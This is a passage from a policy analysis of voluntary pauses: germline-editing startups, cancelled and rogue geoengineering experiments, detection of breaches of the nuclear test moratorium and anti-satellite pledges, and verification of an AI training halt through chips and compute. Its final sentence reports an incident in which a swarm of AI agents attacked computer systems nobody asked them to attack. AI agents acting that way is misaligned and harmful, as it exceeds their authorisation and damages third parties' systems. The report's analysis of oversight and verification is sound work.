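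Preventive is better funded. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, who trained in Doudna's laboratory, raised almost $30 million. KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI among the backers, and Undark adds Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Harrington insists the work is still preclinical, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. The table also draws on the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* and on an interview with Tie in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*.

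| Company | What its people say it will do | What they say it will not do, or will wait for | Reported plans that bear on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin Genomics | Develop embryo editing for severe, well-understood diseases | Will work only in the United States, under ethics oversight and within federal and state rules; no enhancement for now | Tie points to state "Right to Try" laws as a way round federal limits |
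| Preventive | Find out whether new editors can safely correct severe genetic disease | Will not rush to try the technique | Has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates |
| Nucleus Genomics | Support Egli's next studies and eventually bring embryo editing into clinics | Says more work must come first; no pledge reported | Already sells embryo screening, including predictions about intelligence |
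| Bootstrap Bio | Make genetic technology as ordinary as eyeglasses, with intelligence part of the pitch | No pledge reported | Has considered gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras |
| Nucleostream | Its co-founder, Max Berry, argues that germline editing is useful only for enhancement | No pledge reported | Berry has suggested transferring embryos abroad, perhaps within 12 to 24 months given enough money |

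Origin has made the firmest promise, which is to obey the law, but it is also looking for a more favourable law, and that would change what the promise allows. An annual budget provision currently stops American regulators from considering such trials. If Congress dropped it, Origin could apply for a trial without breaking its word. Preventive's promise covers speed and safety but not location, so the company could move to the Emirates and still keep it. None of the companies in the table has promised to wait for the societal consensus that the 2015 committee required.

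Since leaving prison in 2022, He Jiankui has vowed to resume work on gene-edited babies, according to Stein (2025). He and Tie were briefly a couple, but Tie says he has no part in her business.

### The case for going ahead and the case for waiting

For most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, IVF clinics can already test embryos and transfer an unaffected one. Screening can't help when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example when both parents carry two faulty copies of the same gene. The best argument for editing is that these couples have no other way to have a healthy child related to both of them, but they are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which found that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. The 2020 commission thought that up to 200 couples in India might be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and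 that thousands in sub-Saharan Africa could be certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

Supporters of editing also argue that it could cost less than treating patients and would protect later generations. Gene therapy for a living patient routinely costs millions of dollars, whereas Harrington once estimated that editing an embryo might cost a few thousand. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would begin with couples who have no alternative. If the method proved safe, she would then consider women who produce too few embryos to discard any. But editing works best before anyone can tell which embryos are affected, so clinics would have to edit healthy ones too.

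Safety is the strongest argument for waiting. Urnov contrasts embryo editing with ordinary IVF and screening, which clinics have used since 1978 and which avoid the risks of editing. The bioethicist Ana Iltis warned that some harms might not appear until after birth. Early trials would therefore test the method on children who could not consent, and researchers might have to follow them for decades to learn the results.

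Another worry is enhancement. Few couples have no alternative to editing, so disease alone offers a small market. Berry used this point at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley to argue for smarter or taller babies instead. Scientists doubt that editing a few genes would do much for traits such as intelligence, which depend on very many. But Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University expects reluctant parents to feel pressure anyway. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination being offered a change to a child's skin colour and feeling obliged to accept. This danger would remain even if editing were safe, and better technology would make it worse.

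The evidence as of 2026 favors waiting. Nobody can yet check an edited embryo for mosaicism, editing can cause unintended deletions, and a delay harms few couples. It does harm those few, though, and if base editing becomes reliable, waiting will need a better justification than safety.

### What restrained everyone else

One team broke the pause, and most of the scientific world condemned it. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the eight years since, although the methods are public and fertility clinics are common. Another birth could have been kept secret, as the twins' was for about a month. Two explanations other than the profession's restraint account for much of this record.

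Technical immaturity mattered, though not in the way it did for cloning. By 2018 a small team could make heritable edits, but nobody could offer parents a reliable result. That hardly deterred He Jiankui, who wanted to be first. It matters much more to a company, which needs healthy children to attract customers, and to any scientist whose reputation would suffer from a sick child. Immaturity made a breach less rewarding for nearly everyone, but still possible. This protection weakens as editing tools improve.

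Rebrikov is the clearest case of someone who wanted to go ahead but didn't, and the law explains why. He announced a plan, asked for approval, and stopped when he did not get it. The law also influences the American companies, which lobby for new rules or look for a more permissive country. Fear of prison probably deters scientists too, at least in China, where they saw three colleagues prosecuted. But restrictions vary by country, and the companies know where the gaps are.

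The effect of voluntary restraint is harder to isolate. A clean test would need someone who was eager, able and legally free to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but held back because the field had asked for a pause. No such person is on record. Many scientists no doubt refrain out of conviction, including some who edit embryos every week and discard them, but most of them work where such a pregnancy would be illegal anyway. Before the breach, the scientists who relied on private persuasion failed to stop He.

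The shared norm had more effect after the breach. In November 2018 official opinion in China could have gone either way, as the early praise in *People's Daily* shows, and condemnation by Chinese and foreign scientists made it much easier for the authorities to treat the experiment as a disgrace. A scientist who hoped for fame could then see that such an experiment would probably lead to dismissal and a trial. The 2015 statements helped by establishing in advance that the birth of a gene-edited baby would count as a violation. It is still unknown whether they could hold anyone back without a law behind them. Preventive may be the first to test this, if its gene-editing tools become reliable and a country such as the Emirates gives it permission.

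## Halts to outdoor geoengineering experiments

Outdoor geoengineering experiments show what voluntary restraint achieves on its own more clearly than heritable editing does, because for years hardly any law restricted them. *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, an overview by the solar geoengineering information service SRM360, says that no international law prohibits outdoor research on solar geoengineering, or even its use. Several capable teams wanted to go ahead with experiments, and some of them stopped.

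### What the experiments release, and how much

The most studied technique is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it turns into droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect a little sunlight back to space. Volcanoes do the same. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) points out that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by roughly half a degree for about two years. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped suddenly after decades, the warming they had masked would return fast, a danger known as termination shock.

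Marine cloud brightening targets low clouds over the sea. Pumps spray a seawater mist so fine that its salt particles drift up into a cloud, where water condenses around them. The cloud then has more, smaller droplets and reflects more sunlight. The effect is regional and soon fades.

Ocean iron fertilisation uses plankton to take up carbon dioxide, rather than reflecting sunlight. A ship scatters iron compounds where plankton lack iron, the plankton bloom, and some of them sink, taking the carbon with them. It was the first form of geoengineering that governments restricted, in 2008, and the largest unauthorised release so far used iron.

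Stratospheric tests use far less material than deployment would. Researchers at Harvard University planned to release at most about two kilograms of particles from a balloon. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that wants to sell the technology to governments, envisages spraying millions of tons. One million tonnes is about 500 million times Harvard's amount. Cloud tests are also much smaller than deployment would be. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes a British test that would begin with bursts of spray lasting five to ten minutes. Cooling the planet this way would take fleets of ships spraying for decades.

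A small outdoor test poses little physical danger, and most opponents worry instead about what it could lead to. SRM360 reports that some governance experts think the real objection is to the "symbolic act of going outside", which makes geoengineering a more real prospect. Opponents fear that governments and companies would then cut emissions less. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) also describes the risk that one country or company acting alone could cause a global conflict.

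### The halts that governments and scientists asked for

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, met in Nagoya, Japan, and adopted what campaigners call a moratorium on geoengineering. According to the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, in the absence of effective global regulation, governments should prevent any "climate-related geo-engineering activities" that could affect biodiversity until the science is good enough to justify them and the risks have been properly considered. The halt has no expiry date.

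The 2010 decision is not binding, and the paragraph opens by inviting governments "to consider the guidance below" according to their own circumstances and priorities. The United States, where much of the research takes place, signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, so it is not a party. Third World Network reported that the chair of the negotiations called the text "a highly delicate compromise". The parties later asked one another to report what they had done to carry out the decision, and noted that "very few Parties responded", according to InforMEA's *Climate related geoengineering*. At their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, they reaffirmed the decision and urged governments to implement it. ETC Group (2024), the campaigning organisation that had helped bring about the original text, welcomed this as going further than the 2010 decision.

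The decision also makes an exception for small scientific studies. A study must take place in a "controlled setting", respect other countries' environments, meet a need for specific data and undergo a thorough prior assessment. Interpretations differ on how much the decision allows. ETC Group (2010) treated it as prohibiting all geoengineering except studies that meet all four conditions. Umweltbundesamt (2019), Germany's environment agency, concluded that the smallest experiments usually fall outside the decision because it covers only activities that can affect biodiversity. The agency's reading fits the text better, since a footnote defines geoengineering by its large scale and it is hard to see how two kilograms of chalk in the stratosphere could affect biodiversity. But on that reading, the halt barely applies to the experiments that people have fought over.

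An open letter published in January 2022 proposed an international non-use agreement, under which governments would refuse public money for developing solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments on their territory, grant no patents on the technology and never deploy it. More than 60 scholars launched the appeal, and over 320 scientists had endorsed it by that spring, according to the campaigning publication Geoengineering Monitor's *Quarterly review I part 2* (2022). The letter was addressed to governments, so a researcher who continued experimenting would not be breaking a promise. No group of governments has turned the proposal into an agreement.

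At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in early 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert group to examine the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering. African governments and others feared that such a group would make the technology seem respectable, and wanted the assembly to move towards non-use instead. No compromise emerged and Switzerland withdrew its proposal, leaving governments with neither a stronger halt nor a common body to study the question. A similar Swiss proposal had failed in 2019.

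### The case against a halt

Researchers who oppose these halts argue that ignorance is also dangerous. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, published in Physics Today, argues that computer models simplify the atmosphere and that relying on them too heavily can produce false confidence. It also argues that the small experiments proposed so far pose no significant risk to people or the environment. Controlled releases are routine in other fields. Ecologists, for example, raise the carbon dioxide level over plots of land to see how plants respond.

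Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that, six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could use stratospheric injection responsibly or should rule it out. The paper introduces a list of 45 research activities meant to settle the question. Symes (2026), who directs ARIA's programme, writes in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that without public evidence, a government or company might one day deploy the technology with little scrutiny.

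These arguments are strong against a strict reading of the 2010 decision. If governments wait for an adequate scientific basis and also forbid the experiments that would supply it, they could wait forever. That is presumably why the negotiators exempted small studies. The arguments are much weaker against the 2022 letter, because much of the dispute is political. Its signatories believe that no fair system could govern deliberate control of the global climate, and a better measurement of how particles clump together would not change their minds.

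### Three experiments that institutions cancelled

SPICE was a project of British universities, funded by three public research councils. In 2012 the team planned to fly a balloon one kilometre up on a hose and spray water from it, to learn whether a much longer hose could one day carry particles to the stratosphere. Matthew Watson, who led the project, called off the flight himself. ETC Group had campaigned against the test with support from Friends of the Earth, but SRM360 attributes the cancellation to the discovery that two of the researchers held a patent on related technology. Such a conflict of interest would have embarrassed any publicly funded project, but it mattered more here because critics were already watching.

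Harvard's SCoPEx team first proposed its experiment in 2014 and built a steerable gondola that could release particles from a balloon and fly back through the plume to measure them. The team planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, as did Swedish environmental groups. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was to launch the balloon, withdrew, although SRM360 attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government. Harvard's independent advisory committee then recommended consulting people in Sweden before any flight, and the team accepted.

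In July 2023, C2G's *Global status of activities relating to solar radiation modification and its governance* still listed the SCoPEx experiment as planned. Harvard announced in 2024 that it would not proceed with it, after years of controversy over governance and consent (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

The city of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment that had already begun. In April 2024, scientists from the University of Washington started spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum, to test how well their machine made particles of the right size. The city, which is the museum's landlord, learned of the work late and in May ordered it to stop, citing the lease. Consultants hired by the city found no health risk from the spray, but the council voted in June to end the experiment.

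Fear of salt does not easily explain the council's vote. In *First Comes the Science*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) argue that process drove the reaction in both Alameda and Sweden: who decided, whom they consulted, and who found out only afterwards. Both work with an organisation that promotes public deliberation on the subject, so this explanation supports their cause, but it also fits the facts. In each place, a body with no scientific role had the power to refuse the experiment, and did so after people nearby complained that nobody had asked them.

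### Releases that went ahead

In the summer of 2012, a chartered boat spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia, several times more than any earlier scientific experiment had used. Russ George, an American businessman, organised the project. Old Massett, a Haida village, had lent it about 2.5 million Canadian dollars, hoping for more salmon and for carbon credits to sell. The president of the Haida Nation said villagers had voted for what they understood to be a salmon project. Canada's environment ministry said it had not approved the release, opened an investigation and searched the offices of the company behind it in 2013. That year the company parted with George, and the parties to the London Protocol on marine dumping tightened their rules on adding iron to the sea.

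The stratospheric releases have been far smaller. Andrew Lockley, an independent researcher, launched balloons in 2021 and 2022 under the name SATAN, and one of them released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide. Other researchers questioned whether the project had any scientific merit.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up with no scientific purpose, sells "cooling credits". It originally sold one for each gram of sulphur dioxide, claiming that a gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Its founder, Luke Iseman, released the first two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, in 2022. They held a few grams of sulphur dioxide each and carried no instruments, so he could not tell whether they had reached the stratosphere. MIT Technology Review revealed the launches that December. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry said it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments,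 complaining that nobody had given notice or sought consent.

Iseman moved to Nevada and carried on. American law requires operators to report weather modification to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which has no power to forbid it. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from a start-up about its sulphur dioxide releases and said it was reviewing its own powers, but it had issued no rules on solar geoengineering by mid-2026, according to Hester and Segall. Make Sunsets may run out of money before a regulator stops it. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company has 13 months of cash left.

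The Haida Gwaii release is the strongest case for a breach of the 2010 decision, since it was large enough to cause a plankton bloom visible from space and Canada is a party to the convention. The case is weaker for releases of a few grams of sulphur dioxide, which can hardly affect biodiversity. Make Sunsets did flout the outdoor ban that the 2022 signatories wanted, but no government concerned had adopted that ban at the time.

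### Public money, private money and bans in 2025 and 2026

Researchers had little money for this work until recently. The *Solar geoengineering scoping study* (2024) put worldwide research funding from 2008 to 2021 at about $95 million. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, has since committed £56.8 million, and Stardust has raised $75 million, which together exceed the total for those 14 years. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is hesitantly becoming more public and is still divided over money, governance and deployment.

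ARIA is paying for 22 projects, five of which include outdoor experiments. Its rules require the effects of every experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Each team must consult local communities and publish independent environmental and legal assessments before an oversight committee reviews its plan. The committee advises ARIA's chief executive, who makes the final decision. ARIA promises to publish the advice and explain any departure from it.

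| Experiment | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice, Canada | Pumps seawater onto winter ice to thicken it, at first over 0.1 square kilometres | Began in January 2026 |
| Clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Sprays seawater to brighten clouds | Continues earlier Australian work |
| Clouds, United Kingdom | Sprays seawater in short bursts | Not before 2028, and needs further funding |
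| Fog, United Kingdom | Drones charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field | Planned for winter 2027, if approved |
| Mineral dust, location undecided | A glider carries milligrams of dust to the stratosphere in a closed container and brings them back | In early planning |

None of these would release particles into the stratosphere, and Symes wrote in April 2026 that no British site had been confirmed. The programme therefore hasn't yet met the kind of opposition that stopped SCoPEx. Watson, who cancelled the SPICE flight, now leads an ARIA project that uses drones to study volcanic plumes.

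Stardust's activities are much harder to track. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, a 2023 investor presentation said the company had already tested particles outdoors at low altitude. The company told SRM360 that these were only "measurement equipment system checks" with commercial materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. It also planned to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet at 18 kilometres and test its particles inside. According to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles*, the first outdoor experiments were expected as early as April 2026. SRM360 cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

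That April, Stardust published a voluntary code of conduct, E&E News reported in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. Marianna Linz, head of research at the non-profit Reflective, told SRM360 that the company was in "clear violation" of its own principles because it had promised transparency but disclosed nothing specific about its research. Stardust partly addressed that complaint in May, when it posted six papers and revealed that its particles were amorphous silica, half a micron across. Shuchi Talati, who runs the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, told E&E News that a company can't define safety for itself and then certify its own compliance, an objection that more disclosure can't resolve.

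Stardust says it is doing research and development, not deployment. It continues to argue for its particles as a scientific tool. In December 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors, including Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, proposed in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir 2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring systems that any decision would need.

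Some American states have banned geoengineering, starting with Tennessee in 2024 and followed by Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, most of which failed. Florida made certain geoengineering and weather-modification activities a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Tennessee's legislators said that the risks of large-scale geoengineering were poorly understood, according to the Environmental Law Institute, but many of the bills stem partly from the false belief that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. Florida has recorded no violations, and Hester and Segall say the banned activity had never taken place there. The bans could still deter a university in one of these states from attempting such work. Hester and Segall would prefer permits, which would let a state require monitoring and reports.

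Europe has leaned towards a narrower halt. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, while allowing small controlled ones under the right conditions. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) listed an EU call for a moratorium on deployment among that month's main events. Such a halt would not stop ARIA's experiments.

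### Who stopped and who carried on

In the best-known cases, famous institutions gave in to pressure, while small private actors with little to lose went ahead. This pattern holds less well across all nine outdoor activities that SRM360 had identified by 2025.

| Activity | Run by | Openly about solar geoengineering? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle releases in Russia, 2008–2010 | Russian scientists under Yuri Izrael | Yes | Went ahead |
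| E-PEACE, 2011 | American researchers | No, cloud physics | Went ahead |
| SPICE, 2012 | British universities | Yes | Cancelled |
| Great Barrier Reef tests | Southern Cross University | No, protection of the reef | Continue |
| CLOUDLAB, since 2021 | Researchers in the Alps | No, cloud physics | Continues |
| SATAN, 2021–2022 | An independent researcher | Yes | Went ahead |
| SCoPEx | Harvard University | Yes | Cancelled |
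| Make Sunsets | A start-up | Yes | Continues |
| Alameda, 2024 | University of Washington | Yes | Cancelled after it began |

Four of the seven activities run by scientific teams went ahead. These included all three that had another stated purpose, even though the Australian sprayers are similar to the machine on the Hornet. Of the four scientific projects that were openly about solar geoengineering, only the one by Izrael's team in Russia went ahead. Both private projects went ahead. Nine cases are too few to prove much, and which projects were "openly about" geoengineering is a matter of judgment, but a project's stated purpose seems to have mattered more than the material involved.

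Local consent also matters. The Arctic ice experiment is the best counter-example to the simple pattern, because a famous university leads it, a government agency pays for it, and the programme is named for cooling the climate. ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) backed it on condition that it complied with the law, including Indigenous rights, and kept engaging respectfully with local communities. According to ARIA, a Canadian law firm concluded that the project had all its permits and had engaged with local Inuit. The experiment is a mild test, since the team puts water on ice and nothing in the air, but it still contrasts sharply with Kiruna. Haida Gwaii shows the drawback of relying on local consent, because a village paid for that release, apparently without a full account of it.

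Private actors also differ from one another, and what an actor stands to lose predicts its behaviour better than whether it is a university or a company. The Arctic Ice Project, a small American organisation that wanted to spread hollow glass beads on sea ice, ended its research amid environmental concerns. Stardust, a well-funded company, has shelved its outdoor tests, at least for now. Its investors get their money back only if governments become customers, so a scandal could ruin it. Make Sunsets sells to individuals who like what it does, so official disapproval mostly brings it useful publicity.

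### The contrast with germline editing

He Jiankui had a university career to lose, so he doesn't fit the pattern of the reckless outsider. He also had to get past gatekeepers, whereas Iseman needed only balloons and gas, so nobody was in a position to refuse him. Secrecy would have defeated Iseman's purpose because he had credits to sell.

SCoPEx is a cleaner test of restraint without law than any case in gene editing. The team wanted to fly, was able to, and broke no law by planning its flight, but it never flew. Its launch company withdrew and its own advisory committee told it to consult first, so requests for a halt were not the only reason it held back. Harvard could probably have found another launch site, and its decision not to persist suggests that its reputation also mattered.

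Such pressure falls hardest on the people most willing to accept oversight. Harvard, which had an independent committee and published its plans, stopped, while Make Sunsets continued with neither an outside committee nor a scientific plan. Peterson and Nicholson warn that in both fields, voluntary rules applied unevenly can reward those who ignore them. When any one of many actors can proceed, the most optimistic is likely to go first, and in this case the more cautious actors had also withdrawn. As a result, the world has lost some knowledge, and the balloon launches have not stopped.

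One determined team could break the germline pause by producing an edited child, the outcome the pause was meant to prevent. Releasing a few grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon breaks a halt on outdoor experiments but does not cool the planet. Cooling it would take millions of tonnes, specialised aircraft and years of flights, and rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). Nobody has yet had both the means and the wish to deploy at that scale, so the halt on deployment has never been tested.

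## Whether a breach can be detected

A breach can be detected in time only if it leaves a trace, someone is looking, the trace identifies the actor, and the finding comes before the actor has secured the gain. Nobody could hide the fleet of aircraft needed to cool the planet. But He Jiankui kept the pregnancy and birth of gene-edited twins from the public until a reporter found his entry in a clinical trial registry, although several scientists abroad knew of his plans.

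A child born from an edited embryo carries a permanent trace of the edit in their DNA, but nobody screens newborns for edits, and finding one after the birth is too late to prevent the breach. A balloon carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide leaves no trace that instruments would detect, so people know about Make Sunsets, which launches such balloons, mainly because the company advertises.

The chance of being caught, p in the inequality, is the product of the four steps' chances of success, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. In the example with four actors, the pause held as long as p stayed above about 0.2. If three of the steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, the fourth must succeed at least 27 percent of the time. Perfecting the other three would lower that requirement only to 20 percent, so spending more on steps that already work well helps little.

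### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect. In September 1949 an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test, five days after the explosion. Chemists could tell that the debris came from a bomb and roughly when the bomb had exploded. Other instruments picked up the pressure wave in the air.

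Underground explosions were harder to identify, because their seismic waves can look like those of a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to identify most underground explosions above five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the site of any suspicious event. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed, and nobody built the network.

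The nuclear test moratorium was based on separate announcements, with no signed text. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, the day test-ban treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union also refrained. The suspension could continue year by year if the two sides made progress on inspection and disarmament. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March but resumed testing in September, and it tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun.

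American monitors detected both Soviet tests in the first week of the pause. Eisenhower said on 7 November 1958 that the tests had released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold back for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons for almost three years. The pause survived the breach because the United States detected it and chose not to retaliate.

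However, no agreed text defined a test. From January 1960, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments in which a little nuclear material fissioned, releasing less energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. Foreign instruments could not detect the experiments, so no outsider could dispute this.

Eisenhower had extended the American promise to the end of 1959, then let it lapse. On 29 December he declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", though he promised to give notice first. France exploded its first bomb, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and carried out three more tests by April 1961. It had never accepted the moratorium, so it broke no promise. But the Soviet government had said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did,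 and France was a Western power and an American ally, so its tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume.

On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb the next day and more than 50 over the following two months, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but was not ready to start a large atmospheric series until April 1962.

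Three of the four steps worked almost perfectly. The explosions left traces, the Americans were looking for them, and the Soviet government identified itself. But the monitoring system was built to detect explosions, and Washington had no firm warning of the Soviet preparations, which must have taken months. By the time of the first explosion, the Soviet Union had a whole series of tests ready and the United States did not. Soviet leaders also had little to fear from exposure. The main sanction was that the Americans would test too, and they had been publicly free to do so for 20 months. In the inequality, p was close to 1, but s was too small to deter a breach.

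In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could accept this ban because each side could detect violations with its own instruments. They left out underground tests because they could not agree about inspection.

### The pledges on anti-satellite missiles

A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that many countries can track by radar. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,000 trackable fragments, and a Russian test in November 2021 produced about 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests with missiles launched from the Earth's surface. More than 35 countries had made the same promise by 2024, among them Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Australia.

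A pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests can be verified without inspectors. Infrared satellites detect the launch, radars count the fragments, and the orbit shows whose satellite was destroyed. Yet Russia, China and India, three of the only four countries that have destroyed a satellite this way, have not made the pledge. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to nine, Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. Russia and China prefer a treaty against weapons in space and object that the American pledge leaves existing weapons in place.

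Most of the states that signed up had no anti-satellite weapon to test, so their restraint is weak evidence that the pledge works. The pledge does constrain the United States, but the country gives up little by making it, since it has already shown that it can hit a satellite and has more satellites than anyone else to lose to debris. Outsiders can see any such test and so can verify the pledge, but that did not persuade the other three states with such weapons to make one.

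### What outsiders could count in AI

AI development produces nothing as conspicuous as the mushroom cloud from a nuclear test or the ring of debris from an anti-satellite test. Outsiders could try to monitor chips, power use, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the finished model's capabilities, or the research behind it.

Chips and power leave the clearest physical traces. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at half its top speed, so a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 11,600 of them for 100 days. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 16 megawatts, about as much as 13,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph such a site, and the local utility has to supply its power. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 116 chips for the same period, and its power use would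 not stand out in an office district.

Inspectors cannot tell from a data centre's electricity bill what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Most AI chips also do not belong to the companies that a pause would cover. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so inspectors will have more chips to find with every year of delay.

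A model's capabilities are closer to what people fear, but measuring them requires access to the model, which outsiders may not have while a company is using the model internally before release. Research is the hardest to detect, because a better training method may exist only as a few hundred lines of code and some conversations.

### A treaty design, and how much of it exists

The most detailed plan for making an AI halt verifiable starts with chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between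 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted.

To enforce those limits, the coalition would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, reports from owners, intelligence agencies, data on power use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would then track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. It would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

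Inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored facilities were training new models or running existing ones. They would begin with continuous physical access and later rely on tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which the coalition would have to develop. Training limits alone would not stop people from developing better algorithms, so the draft also prohibits some research. Compliance with that ban would be checked through interviews and whistleblowers.

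| Part of the design | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10^24 operations | Laws with higher thresholds, 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California, which impose duties on developers but forbid no training |
| Census of existing chips | Outside estimates and companies' own records, but no international register |
| Tracking of new chips | American export controls, which cover sales abroad and not chips used at home |
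| Monitored facilities and inspectors | No international inspectorate; evaluators invited in by some companies |
| Chips that report their own use | Research and partial tools, but no system that rival governments have agreed to trust |
| Limits on dangerous research | No international prohibition; some legal protection for whistleblowers |

Most of what is needed to detect a breach exists in some form, but no institution yet combines it. Scher and colleagues thought their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they acknowledged that the political will was missing and that advances in AI could weaken the design. Their draft is also written for a binding treaty. Companies in a voluntary pause could adopt its limits and open their own sites to inspectors, but they could not search for chips elsewhere.

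### Why training compute is a leaky measure

Limits on compute appeal to treaty designers because chips can be counted, but the same number of operations produces a better model every year. Suppose, for illustration, that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a run at an unchanged limit would achieve what would take 27 times as much compute today. More generally, if efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed limit C permits the equivalent of C·g^t in today's compute after t years. To keep the permitted capability constant, the limit would have to fall by a factor of g each year, and each cut would bring in smaller and less visible clusters.

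In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models it had released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. Many took "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure covers both the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards.

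Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research. He added that a rule based only on the 10^26 threshold had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

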